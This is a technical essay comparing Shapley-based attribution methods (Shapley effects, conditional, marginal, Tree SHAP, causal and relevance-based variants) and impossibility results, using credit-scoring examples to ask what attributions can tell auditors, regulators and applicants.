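Having many copies of an input also limits a use of Shapley effects that Iooss and Prieur recommend. They argue that an analyst can hold an input constant if its Shapley effect is close to zero, because the input then makes no significant contribution, either through interactions or through its dependence on other inputs. But if a credit file contains 100 near-copies of one influential feature, each has a Shapley effect of about 1%. Holding one of them constant at random may do no harm, because the other 99 preserve the information. But an auditor who dismissed every feature below 5% would dismiss all 100, including the only one the model uses.

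Verdinelli and Wasserman attribute the problem to the Shapley axioms. The Shapley rule averages over all sets of inputs, and they ask why it should matter how an importance measure behaves on the many small sets that predict badly. They doubt that importance should add up when inputs interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean, since an input with ten times the value of another need not be ten times as important in practice.

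They propose three axioms of their own for measuring how the expected outcome depends on an input:

- Functional dependence: importance is zero if and only if the expected outcome, as a function of the inputs, does not involve the input.
- Freedom from correlation: importance may depend on how the input varies and on how the other inputs vary, but not on how they vary together.
- Linear agreement: in a linear model, the importance of an input is its squared coefficient.

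For f(X) = X1, these axioms give X1 an importance of 1 and X2 an importance of 0 unless X1 and X2 are perfectly correlated. The Shapley effect violates all three axioms. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that the linear axiom is debatable, and they call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain". Removing the influence of correlation requires estimating outcomes for combinations of inputs that rarely or never occur, which introduces its own bias.

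Iooss and Prieur make the stronger case if the aim is only to divide variance into shares. First-order indices that add up to 181% are hard to present as shares, and Shapley effects fix this without producing negative numbers. But Verdinelli and Wasserman are right that a share of 40.5% does not show whether an input matters through the formula or through its correlation with something else, which an overseer investigating a proxy needs to know. Reporting the first-order and total indices beside the Shapley effect would help, since the 40.5% is the average of a first-order index of 81% and a total index of 0%, and that gap points to correlation.

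### What can be identified from a table of scores

These results show that each global Shapley effect has exactly one value once the model and the joint distribution of its inputs are fixed, even when the inputs are copies of each other. They only partly settle whether that value can be recovered from data. A Shapley effect depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and scores, so a regulator could in principle estimate it from a large enough table of applicants and their scores, without access to the model. In practice, the regulator would have to estimate the expected score given each of a very large number of feature sets, without the Sobol' bounds to check the result.

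Two models that give every possible applicant the same score have the same Shapley effects, whatever their formulas contain. A regulator can therefore use these effects to learn how information about the scores is spread across the inputs, but not whether the lender's formula uses a particular input. To find that out, someone has to read the formula or run the model on combinations of inputs that may not be in the table.

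## What conditional, marginal and causal attributions each determine

Software that explains single decisions often runs the model on combinations of inputs that belong to no real person. For example, a SHAP program might combine one applicant's neighbourhood with another's repayment history and record the model's score. Researchers disagree about whether to use such combinations, and avoiding them can give very different reasons for the same decision.

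### Two ways to leave a feature out

For an applicant with inputs x, conditional attribution gives a set of features u the worth

v(u) = E[f(X) | Xu = xu] − E[f(X)]

This is the average score of people who share the applicant's values on the features in u, minus the average score of everyone. Marginal attribution uses

v(u) = E[f(xu, X−u)] − E[f(X)]

Here the program keeps the applicant's values for the features in u, copies the other values from a random person in the background data, and averages the model's scores over many records combined this way.

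Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula, but their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, makes the calculation feasible by assuming that the features are independent. It therefore estimates the marginal values, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020).

The running example, f(X) = X1, shows how much the two can differ. X1 is repayment history, X2 is neighbourhood wealth, and ρ is their correlation.

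| Known features | Conditional worth | Marginal worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | x1 | x1 |
| X2 | ρx2 | 0 |
| X1 and X2 | x1 | x1 |

Averaging what each feature adds over the two possible orders gives these attributions to X1 and X2:

Conditional: (x1 − ρx2/2, ρx2/2)

Marginal: (x1, 0)

Let ρ be 0.9, and take an applicant whose repayment history is one standard deviation below average and whose neighbourhood is 1.5 below. The score is −1. Conditional attribution gives −0.325 to repayment history and −0.675 to the neighbourhood, while marginal attribution gives −1 and 0. Conditional attribution puts about two thirds of the score on a feature the model does not use, and a refusal notice based on it would list the neighbourhood first.

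Conditional attributions can also differ between people whom the model treats identically. Suppose a second applicant has the same repayment history but lives in a neighbourhood half a standard deviation above average. This applicant's score is also −1, but the conditional attributions are −1.225 for repayment history and +0.225 for neighbourhood. The attribution to repayment history is almost four times as large as it was for the first applicant.

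### What information fixes each value

Suppose that X1 and X2 are equal for every applicant and have mean zero. Three models could then produce the same scores: one returns x1, another returns x2, and the third returns their average. For an applicant with x1 = x2 = t, the attributions are as follows.

| Model | Score | Conditional attributions | Marginal attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | t | (t/2, t/2) | (t, 0) |
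| x2 | t | (t/2, t/2) | (0, t) |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | t | (t/2, t/2) | (t/2, t/2) |

Either feature alone determines t, so in all three models every non-empty set of features has a conditional worth of t, and each feature is credited with t/2. The marginal calculation instead runs each model on hybrids such as (t, X2), where X2 comes from another person. The average score of these hybrids is t in the model that returns x1, 0 in the model that returns x2, and t/2 in the model that returns the average.

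There are infinitely many such models. For any number w, the model w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 gives each applicant the same score t, with marginal attributions of wt to X1 and (1 − w)t to X2. With w = 3, these are 3t and −2t. Someone who sees only inputs and scores therefore can't determine the marginal attribution to X1, which could be any number unless t is zero.

Any two models that agree on the support have the same conditional attributions, as with Shapley effects, because the formula averages scores only over inputs that occur. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) base their case for conditional attribution on this property in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*.

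The two versions therefore require different evidence. Conditional attributions depend only on the distribution of the inputs and the model's scores within the support, so a large enough table of past applications and scores is sufficient to determine them. Marginal attributions require the model's output on hybrids, some of which may never occur. Someone who can run the code can obtain those outputs, but an outsider with only a table of scores may be unable to, however long the table is. Marginal attributions do not, however, require knowing how the known features are related to the missing ones.

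That relationship is hard to learn. With d features there are 2^d sets to condition on, and few people in the data match an applicant on more than a handful of features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that averaging the model's output over exact matches can give every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. This happens when nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's value on any feature, because every non-empty set then matches only the applicant. Averaging over near matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

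"Marginal attribution" can also mean more than one quantity. A program can copy all the missing values from one background person, which preserves the correlations among them, or draw each missing value separately. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two yes/no features that are always equal and are "yes" half the time. The model scores 1 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise. Its average score is 0.5 when both values come from the same person but 0.25 when they are drawn separately. For an applicant with two "yes" values, each feature's attribution is therefore 0.25 under the first method and 0.375 under the second. An auditor who wants to reproduce a lender's marginal attributions must know which method the lender used.

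### The case for marginal attribution

The best argument for marginal attribution is in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. A person's debts may affect where they live, but typing a different debt into a lender's program does not change the neighbourhood entry. If an analyst sets some entries by hand and leaves the others at their natural values, the marginal formula gives exactly the expected output. The analyst does not need to know what causes what in the outside world, because the only causal relationship involved is between the program's entries and its output.

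On this view, Kernel SHAP's shortcut was correct, and researchers who tried to bring it closer to the conditional formula were making it worse. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with conditional attribution using two yes/no features that always agree and a model that returns the first. Conditional attribution gives the second feature, which the model ignores, a value of x1/2 − 1/4, which is a quarter of a point for or against every applicant.

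Shapley's dummy axiom does not rule this out, because it applies to the value function rather than the model. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state a dummy axiom for the model itself: if changing a feature never changes the model's output, the feature must receive zero attribution. Marginal attribution satisfies this axiom, but conditional attribution does not. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a model of diabetes progression to ten features. The fitted model used only three, but conditional attribution also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor using conditional attribution to check that a lender had removed a banned feature could wrongly conclude that the model still used it.

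Sundararajan and Najmi also prove a uniqueness theorem for the simplest marginal method, Baseline Shapley, which fills in missing features from a single reference person. Under some technical conditions, only this method satisfies the model versions of the dummy, additivity and symmetry axioms together with two further requirements. Changing a feature's units must not change its attribution, and if raising a feature never lowers the score, raising it must never lower its attribution. The theorem is about models rather than abstract value functions, so it addresses part of their own objection to Shapley's uniqueness result, but an analyst still has to choose the reference person.

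Another of their objections to conditional attribution is weaker. They report that the attributions for the sum of two models can differ from the sum of the attributions for each. But in their example, they include only one feature when explaining each model and two when explaining the sum. If both features are included throughout, the attributions do add up, so the example shows that conditional attributions depend on which features are included.

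Kumar and colleagues turn this dependence into a more serious objection. They show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes the conditional attributions of all the features, although the copy contains no new information. In the running example, suppose that the lender's data contain k identical columns for neighbourhood wealth, all of which the model ignores. Repayment history comes before all of them in 1/(k + 1) of the orders, so its conditional attribution is

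x1 − [k / (k + 1)] × ρx2

For the first applicant this is −0.325 with one column, −0.1 with two and about +0.01 with three. Two redundant columns are enough to make a bad repayment history, the only input the model uses, count slightly in the applicant's favour. The marginal attribution is −1 in all three cases.

### The case for conditional attribution

Frye and colleagues argue that a model's formula can be misleading. Suppose a model uses the applicant's sex, and the other features determine sex exactly. The lender could replace sex in the formula with a calculation based on those features. Every applicant would get the same score as before, but the marginal attribution to sex would fall to zero because the new formula does not include it. The conditional attribution would not change. A regulator concerned with how a lender treats people would have little reason to want different attributions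 for the two models, and a lender could use the marginal attribution to hide the model's dependence on sex.

This is a strong objection to treating a marginal attribution of zero as proof of fair treatment. But conditional attribution has the opposite weakness, since it also gives credit to a trait merely correlated with something the model uses legitimately. In the running example, the neighbourhood receives −0.675 whether the lender chose repayment history for its predictive value or as a covert proxy for the neighbourhood, so the size of the attribution does not help an overseer tell these cases apart.

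*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes an audit that could have the same weakness. The auditor trains a classifier to predict a protected trait from the model's Shapley attributions. If the classifier does better than chance, the auditor concludes that the model treats groups differently. Suppose that race is related to neighbourhood wealth but not to repayment history. The model f(X) = X1 then gives all racial groups the same distribution of scores, and its marginal attributions contain no information about race. But the conditional attribution to X2 is ρx2/2, which varies with neighbourhood wealth, so the classifier can use it to predict race. With conditional attributions, the audit would flag a model whose scores are unrelated to race.

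The best experimental evidence for conditional attribution comes from a task in which Frye and colleagues knew the right explanation. In 99% of the records they generated, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden yes/no state. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite state. A standard outlier detector separated the two kinds perfectly. Since the first five features make an outlier unusual, the researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five received the five largest attributions. Marginal explanations were wrong about a quarter of the time with the least noise and two thirds with the most. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

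Much of this gap arises because an outlier detector responds to whether features fit together, and mixing two ordinary records often produces one whose features don't. The marginal calculation therefore compared each outlier with a background full of artificial outliers. A credit model that adds up points for separate features would not have this problem, but one that checks applications for inconsistencies, as a fraud detector does, might.

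Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended Kernel SHAP to estimate conditional attributions. In a simulation with ten skewed features, their best method had a mean absolute error of 0.20, compared with 1.18 for the original Kernel SHAP. Because they measured error against the true conditional values, the result shows, like the running example, that marginal attributions are a poor substitute for conditional ones. It does not show which of the two an overseer should want.

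In their mortgage example, Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, then sorted the features into 12 groups by correlation. For one customer, their method found that one group raised the predicted risk more than any other, while the original Kernel SHAP found that the same group lowered it more than any other. Aas and colleagues trust their own method because of how it performed in the simulations. But both results are Shapley values of the same prediction, and the customer would get opposite advice from them.

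### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, propose a truce. They recommend marginal attribution to people who want to understand a particular model, and conditional attribution to people who use a model to learn about the world. In a linear model with coefficients βj and feature means μj, the marginal attribution to feature j is simply

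βj(xj − μj)

In a linear model, correlation between features does not affect marginal attributions, whereas conditional attribution spreads credit among correlated features. For example, if f(X) = X1 + 2·X2 + 3·X3, each feature has mean zero and an applicant has a value of 1 on all three, the marginal attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If X2 and X3 are jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and X1 is independent of both, the conditional attributions are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the conditional attributions to X2 and X3 both approach 2.5.

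To support the use of marginal attribution for loans, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, an online lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution, then reset up to ten of them to their means, one at a time, in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was nearly guaranteed, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so resetting a feature to its mean changes them by exactly that feature's marginal attribution. The experiment confirms that marginal attributions describe the effect of changing one input to the model while holding the others fixed, but an applicant who pays off a debt may change several inputs at once.

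Chen and colleagues' example of learning about the world uses gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did, because they also credited genes the Lasso had dropped. But Chen and colleagues also improved the marginal results by switching to an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours. A scientist looking for candidate genes may therefore do better to change the model than the attribution method.

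Conditional attribution can also give credit to a feature that is outside the model. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health records of about 25,000 Americans. When they included body mass index in the attribution, it received conditional credit although the model did not use it, and the credit of the other features shrank. They suggest using this to check whether a model depends indirectly on a trait that its developers left out. They acknowledge that an auditor can find proxies for such a trait by simpler means, such as a correlation analysis.

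For overseers, "true to the model" is still ambiguous, because it could mean true to the program or true to how the program treats the people it actually scores. When X1 always equals X2, conditional attributions fully describe how those people are treated, and they are the same for all three models because the models give each person the same score. Marginal attributions describe the program, including what it would do with inputs that nobody has. A regulator who wants to verify that a lender has deleted an input needs to know about the program. To find out whether low scores go mostly to poor neighbourhoods, a regulator can compare the scores directly, without an attribution.

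### What happens outside the data

Marginal attribution describes the program exactly, but it gives weight to parts of the program that no training data have shaped. Even the running example, in which every combination is possible, relies on very unusual hybrids. At ρ = 0.9, people from the first applicant's neighbourhood have an average repayment score of −1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A hybrid takes its repayment score from a random person, and half of all people score above zero. Half of the hybrids therefore score more than three standard deviations above the neighbourhood's average.

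Other hybrids are impossible. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with a third feature that is the product of the first two. A lender's model might similarly include debt, income and their ratio. The marginal calculation then pairs one applicant's debt and income with another applicant's ratio, and the model's output for such an entry reflects nothing it has learned.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows how models behave in such regions. It studies permutation importance, which shuffles one feature among the records and measures how much worse the predictions get, so it uses the same kind of hybrids. In one simulation, nine of ten features affected the outcome. Five of the nine had equal coefficients, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. A linear regression ranked the five equally. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated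 pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose true coefficient was 20% larger.

A smaller experiment by Hooker and Mentch shows why. They generated 200 points with two highly correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome, and trained a random forest on them. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended mainly on the relevant feature. Away from the data, they varied with both features, because each tree reuses predictions from whichever part of the data its last splits happen to reach. A marginal attribution would correctly show that the forest responds to the irrelevant feature. But much of that response would occur at points that don't describe anyone the model would score, so an overseer could mistake an effect of extrapolation for a reason behind real decisions.

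One remedy is to use only realistic hybrids. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes several importance measures that reduce or eliminate extrapolation, and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) applies the same idea to marginal attribution. However, the three models above differ only outside the support, so any method that evaluates them only within it must give all three the same attributions and cannot reveal which input the program reads.

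### Tree SHAP computes something else

Many credit models are collections of decision trees, and Tree SHAP is a fast algorithm for computing their attributions. One version runs hybrids through the trees and computes marginal attributions. Another, called path-dependent, needs no background data. It follows the applicant's branch at a split on a known feature, but at a split on a missing feature it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that this amounts to assuming the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

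The result is in general neither a conditional nor a marginal attribution. Suppose a model scores an applicant 1 if they have both a steady income and a clean record, and 0 otherwise. In the training data, 40% of people have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only a steady income, and 10% have only a clean record. An applicant with both scores 0.6 above average. Conditional and marginal attribution both split this equally, giving 0.3 each to income and the record.

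Suppose the tree splits on income first and then, for people with a steady income, on the record. If only income is known, the algorithm follows the steady-income branch, where 80% of people have a clean record, and returns 0.8. If only the record is known, half the weight goes to the branch without a steady income, which scores 0, and the algorithm returns 0.5. It therefore attributes 0.45 to income and 0.15 to the record. A tree that splits on the record first gives the same score to every possible input, but the algorithm then attributes 0.15 to income and 0.45 to the record.

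Path-dependent values can therefore change even when the input distribution and the model's output at every possible input stay the same. Frye and colleagues saw this effect in real data on drug use, where the algorithm gave extra credit to the most predictive feature, which trees tend to split on early. In the ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues, the algorithm's error was 1.18, the same as Kernel SHAP's. A lender that reports using "Tree SHAP" has not specified its attributions unless it also names the version. For the path-dependent version, an auditor also needs the trees themselves.

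### Attributions that use a causal graph

Neither marginal nor conditional attribution accounts for how features affect each other in the world. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a salary model. Age affects education and seniority, education affects seniority, and all three affect salary. Marginal attribution ignores that a degree can lead to a more senior job. Conditional attribution includes that effect, but it also treats the degree as evidence about the employee's age, even though getting a degree doesn't change age.

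Causal versions replace "given that a feature has this value" with "if someone set the feature to this value". The usual notation for the latter is do(Xu = xu). Setting a feature changes whatever it causes and leaves its own causes as they were. Tom Heskes and colleagues introduced causal Shapley values, with the value function

v(u) = E[f(X) | do(Xu = xu)] − E[f(X)]

Yonghan Jung and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values, which use the real outcome Y instead of the model's output f(X), a difference that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. In lending, a causal Shapley value divides the predicted risk of default, whereas a do-Shapley value concerns actual default.

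Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for a different action. In their argument, the analyst changes one of the program's inputs, so no other input changes. In the causal versions, someone changes the applicant's actual circumstances, and other features may change as a result. The marginal formula is correct for the first action, but is correct for the second only in special cases.

Observational data do not reveal directly what would happen if someone intervened. Parafita and colleagues state conditions under which they nevertheless determine the do-Shapley values. The analyst must know the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For every set of features, the graph must allow the analyst to rewrite the expected outcome under intervention as a formula that involves only observable quantities. And every combination of values must have a positive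 probability. In the salary example, the effect of setting education to e is

E[Y | do(e)] = E over A of E[Y | e, A]

where A is age. The analyst compares people of the same age with different levels of education, then averages over the ages in the whole population.

The requirement applies to up to 2^d sets, each of which may need its own formula and fitted models. Parafita and colleagues avoid most of this work by fitting one complete causal model to the data. If an effect is identifiable, any model that has the right graph and reproduces the observed distribution gives the right answer, even if its internal equations are wrong. They also reduce the number of sets they must calculate separately, though exact computation still takes exponential time. Their method doesn't correct a wrong graph, and credit files with impossible combinations still violate the condition on probabilities.

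The running example shows how much depends on the graph. One possibility is that a poor repayment history forces people into cheaper neighbourhoods:

X1 → X2, with X2 = ρ·X1 + noise

Another is that living in a poor neighbourhood makes it harder to repay:

X2 → X1, with X1 = ρ·X2 + noise

With Gaussian noise of variance 1 − ρ², both graphs produce the same joint distribution, so we could not tell which is right from any number of past applications. Under the first graph, setting the neighbourhood's wealth does not change repayment history. The set containing only X2 therefore has value zero, and the causal attributions are (x1, 0), the same as the marginal ones. Under the second graph, setting the neighbourhood's wealth to x2 changes the expected repayment history to ρx2, so the causal attributions are (x1 − ρx2/2, ρx2/2), the same as the conditional ones.

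A hidden common cause can make the causal attribution unidentifiable even if everyone agrees on the graph. Suppose that the neighbourhood affects repayment history with an unknown strength b, and that family wealth, which the lender does not record, affects both. The causal attribution to the neighbourhood is then b·x2/2, but the observed correlation combines b with the influence of family wealth. Any value of b fits the data, since a suitable influence of family wealth can account for the rest of the correlation.

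People who agree on the graph can still disagree about how to share the credit. Causal Shapley values average over all orders, including those in which an effect comes before its cause. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye proposed with other colleagues in 2019, allow only orders in which causes come first. Sun and colleagues credit each arrow in the graph, then assign that credit to the feature where the arrow starts. They aim to separate what a feature inherits from its causes from what it contributes itself.

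If the neighbourhood affects repayment history, both of these methods give the same result in the running example. People from the first applicant's neighbourhood have an average repayment score of −1.35, so the neighbourhood receives −1.35. The applicant's own score of −1 is 0.35 higher, so repayment history receives +0.35.

| Method | Assumed direction of cause | Repayment history | Neighbourhood |
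|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley | History affects neighbourhood | −1 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley | Neighbourhood affects history | −0.325 | −0.675 |
| Asymmetric or arrow-based | Neighbourhood affects history | +0.35 | −1.35 |

The applicant, the model and the data are the same in every row. Yet a lender could truthfully tell this applicant that repayment history was the whole reason for the low score, was a third of the reason, or counted in the applicant's favour. Which explanation the lender gives depends on its rule for dividing the attribution among features and on an assumption about the world that it cannot test with its data.

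## Theorems on what attributions cannot reveal

Suppose a lender and its regulator agree on the model, the value function and the background data, and the software computes the Shapley values exactly. Each attribution then has a single correct value, but that value may still not answer the applicant's or the regulator's question. Several theorems make this precise, and some of the failures they describe occur even when the features are independent.

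### The same attribution with opposite advice

Let x be the amount of credit an applicant already has open, on a scale where it follows a standard Gaussian distribution. Consider two models that use only this feature:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 1 + x − x²

Both models have an average score of 0, and both give a score of 1 to an applicant with x = 1. The Shapley value of open credit is therefore +1 in both. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1. Opening a little more credit would raise this applicant's score under f and lower it by about the same amount under g. Without knowing which model the lender uses, the applicant cannot work out from the attribution whether opening more credit would improve their score.

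An attribution of zero is just as ambiguous. If the model is x², the average score and this applicant's score are both 1, so open credit has an attribution of zero, as it would in a model that ignored it. Yet the slope at x = 1 is 2. Conversely, the model min(x, 0), whose score rises with open credit only up to the average, is flat around this applicant but gives open credit an attribution of about +0.40.

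A Shapley value compares an applicant's score with an average over the whole population, but the applicant wants to know what the model does with slightly different inputs. This mismatch exists even with a single feature, where there is no correlation between features and conditional and marginal attribution are the same.

### Why no reading of the attribution helps

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this ambiguity affects every attribution method with two properties:

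- Completeness: the attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score over the background data. This is the efficiency axiom applied to a prediction.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution is what its own function would receive alone.

Marginal SHAP has both properties, and Integrated Gradients has them for sufficiently smooth models. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the applicant's. Conditional attribution is not linear in this sense when features are correlated, since it gives credit to X2 in the model f(X) = X1. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional attribution but leave the proof to future work. When the features are independent, conditional and marginal attributions are equal, so the existing theorem covers both.

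The theorem treats the overseer's task as a hypothesis test. The overseer picks one applicant, one feature and a distance δ, and wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output changes as the feature moves by up to δ. For example, the first hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature and the second that it falls. The overseer sees the attributions and applies some rule, possibly randomised, for rejecting the first hypothesis. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of keeping the first hypothesis, over all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting the first hypothesis, over all models for which the second is true.

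Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability τ achieves a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based on the attributions does better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The two main conditions are that some of the background data lie outside the range being tested, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside that range with linear pieces outside it. Moderately sized ReLU neural networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

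The proof generalises the example of open credit. For any behaviour inside the range, we can build a model that uses only the feature in question, follows that behaviour inside the range, and continues as a straight line outside it. By linearity and completeness, the feature's attribution is the applicant's score minus the average score. Changing the slope of the outer line changes the average but not the behaviour near the applicant, so for any target attribution φ, some slope makes the attribution exactly φ. We can therefore build one such model for each hypothesis, both with an attribution of zero. A rule that rejects with probability r when the attribution is zero has a specificity of at most 1 − r and a sensitivity of at most r.

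"No better than random guessing" thus describes the worst case. If people know nothing else about the model, no way of reading its SHAP values has a better guarantee than a coin toss. This does not mean that people who read SHAP values are wrong half the time. Extra information can help a great deal. In a linear model, anyone who knows the applicant's distance from the mean can divide the marginal attribution by it to recover the coefficient, unless the distance is zero. And a lender that constrains its model so that higher debt never improves an applicant's score knows the direction of that effect without any attribution.

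Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. One is recourse, which here means finding out whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the output. The other is detecting spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that a diagnostic model should ignore. They cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials as an example of researchers drawing such conclusions from attributions. The researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

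### From the worst case to trained models

A worst-case theorem would matter less if the troublesome models were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. In a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs for more than a quarter of the curves.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets. For a sample of test cases, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these changes little better than chance in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, such as using the slope at the test case, sometimes did much better on the five tabular data sets, one of which concerned credit approval. Every method was close to chance on the three image data sets.

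The recourse result partly reflects the rule tested in the experiments, which predicted that raising a feature would raise the output whenever its attribution exceeded some threshold. This rule fails even in a linear model. A feature with a positive coefficient has a negative marginal attribution for everyone below the mean, although raising it would help them as much as anyone else. This may explain why Integrated Gradients did better when the reference input was each feature's minimum rather than its mean, because nobody is below the minimum. A reader who considered where the applicant stood relative to the mean would probably have done better than these experiments suggest. But some practitioners do use attributions this way, and the theorem covers every other rule too.

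### Running the model instead

An auditor who can run the model can measure its local behaviour directly. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit for each unit of change in a feature, and the auditor wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more. Five queries at steps of 0.01 are enough, because if the output changes by that much anywhere in the range, it must also differ from its starting value at the nearest query point.

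Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for queries at random points. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a change of this size with a probability above 90% and never raise a false alarm. The guarantee requires a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. Decision trees have no such limit because their output changes in jumps, but an auditor who has the trees can test one value between each pair of neighbouring split points.

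The theorem therefore means that an auditor cannot infer the model's response near a particular applicant from a list of attributions, but the auditor can easily measure that response for a few features at a time by querying the model. An applicant who has only a refusal letter is worse off, because the letter gives them the attributions but they cannot query the model.

### Features that could not have changed the decision

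Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva asked instead whether a feature mattered to a particular decision at all. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

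Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four yes/no features, which might describe a lender's document check. The program flags an application for review if the applicant is a new customer and exactly one of three documents is missing. All 16 combinations of features are equally likely. Take a new customer with no missing documents, whose application the program does not flag. The three documents together guarantee this result for new and existing customers alike, so being new is irrelevant. The Shapley values are:

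| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| New customer | No | +0.172 |
| First document present | Yes | −0.120 |
| Second document present | Yes | −0.120 |
| Third document present | Yes | −0.120 |

The irrelevant feature has the largest value. The features are independent, so switching between conditional and marginal attribution would change nothing.

A defender of Shapley values could reply that the program flags new customers twice as often as the average applicant, and that +0.172 reflects this extra risk, which the complete documents then offset. Marques-Silva and Huang reject an answer based on the sign of the value, because being new plays no role in producing or changing this decision. Both sides have a point, because the Shapley value describes how knowing a feature changes the expected output across hypothetical applicants, including many with missing documents, while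 relevance describes what would guarantee this one decision.

A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. In one of a family of models studied in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), the output is 1 if x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, the output is −0.5 when x2 = 0 and 1.5 when x2 = 1. For an input of (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output. Yet learning x1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. The Shapley value averages these two changes, so x1 has a value of 0, while x2 has a value of 0.25. An auditor would notice x1's influence from the separate changes but not from their average.

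Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7% of them, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. In 1.9%, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature the largest absolute value. These failures are less common as a share of all function-input pairs, at about 10% and 0.16%. The examples are therefore not isolated, but these rates can't tell us how often a real refusal notice would go wrong, because most of these functions look nothing like a credit model.

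The first examples could also be criticized for using only yes/no features and for requiring classes to be treated as numbers. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extended the result to features with more than two values and to models with more than two classes. Létoffé and colleagues then found examples among models with numerical outputs, including continuous models with limited steepness and models that are as smooth as desired. These extensions show that the failures don't depend on yes/no data, but they leave open whether an overseer should want an attribution to measure relevance.

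### Repairing the value function

The 2023 papers presented the examples as a refutation of Shapley values for explanation. The same researchers later located the fault elsewhere. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the failures to the usual value function rather than the Shapley rule, and criticises rival proposals that abandon the rule for producing unsatisfactory measures of their own. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, recommend a different value function:

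v(u) = 1 if the features in u are sufficient for the decision, and 0 otherwise

With this value function, a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the document check, each document receives 1/3 and being a new customer receives 0. In the two-feature model, x1 receives 1 and x2 receives 0.

However, the new values do not show whether a feature pushes the score up or down. They also give no credit to a set of features that guarantees the decision in every case but one, even if that case never occurs in practice. For numerical outputs, someone must decide how large a change counts as a different result.

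The values are also hard to compute, so for complex models Létoffé and colleagues check sufficiency only within a sample of inputs, such as the training data. But if no one else in the training data shares any of the applicant's feature values, all features receive equal credit, as with conditional attribution by exact matches.

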